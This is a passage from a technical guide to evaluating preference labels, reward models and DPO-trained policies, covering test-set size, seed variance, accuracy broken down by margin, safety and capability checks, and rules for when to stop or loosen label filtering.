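A test set of 300 pairs can detect only a large difference between the two models. If the models give different answers on 20% of the test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so a lead of 2 points would be weak evidence that one model is better. If the team adds 300 random test pairs in each of three later projects with similar prompts, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

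Results also vary by chance between training runs. Suppose each method's benchmark score has a standard deviation of 0.01 across random seeds. The difference between single runs of two methods then has a standard error of 0.014. Melikidze and colleagues count a lead of 0.02 as the smallest significant one for reward models, but even that could be due to chance. Five runs of each method reduce the standard error to 0.006. For policies, the team should also report the worst run, because the average may not show that one run collapsed.

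Accuracy should be broken down by margin, because a change in the mix of pairs can look like a change in the model. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the clearest pairs and 54.7% of near ties. In a test set containing only these two groups, raising the share of near ties from 20% to 40% would lower overall accuracy from 75.5% to 70.3%, even if the model stayed the same. The groups should be based on annotators' ratings or a separate judge, since the tested model's own margins change with training.

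The policy needs tests of general ability and safety as well as a win rate, because Oh and colleagues found that win rate can rise while general ability falls. Similarly, DPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's safety score from 92.1 to 88.9, while raising its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7 and its score on a mathematics benchmark from 74.4 to 86.6.

Finally, the team should measure what share of its purchased labels it later discards, separately for random and actively chosen pairs. In the failure described above, the filter removes 70% of the labels on chosen pairs but would remove only 20% of those on random pairs. By comparing these rates, the team can find the conflict between the two rules before it trains a policy. It can also make this comparison before buying any labels, by applying the planned filter to the pairs it intends to label.

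### When to stop or loosen a rule

The team should stop active selection if random selection at equal cost does as well in two successive rounds, within the margin of error. It should also stop if annotators are nearly evenly split on the chosen pairs. Suppose the team buys second opinions for a random sample of the first 200 pairs, and the two annotators disagree on 45% of the sample. If each response wins half the time overall, the earlier calculation for repeated votes implies that about 90% of the variance in those labels is irreducible, so the model would learn very little from more labels of the same kind.

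A team with a large dataset may use the learning curve to decide when to stop buying labels. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than a chosen amount to the average benchmark score, such as 0.3 points. A small team could apply the same idea to each round of 200 labels, although it would need several seeds and a larger test set to measure such a small gain.

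To check whether a filter is too strict, the team can have new annotators judge 50 dropped pairs and 50 kept ones without knowing which are which. If the annotators confirm the dropped labels about as often as the kept ones, the filter isn't removing much label noise, and the team should lower the threshold for the reward model. DPO needs a separate test, because a correct label on two very similar responses can still do harm. The team should train one DPO policy with the dropped pairs and one without, and loosen the filter if the extra pairs improve results on difficult prompts without lowering capability or safety scores.
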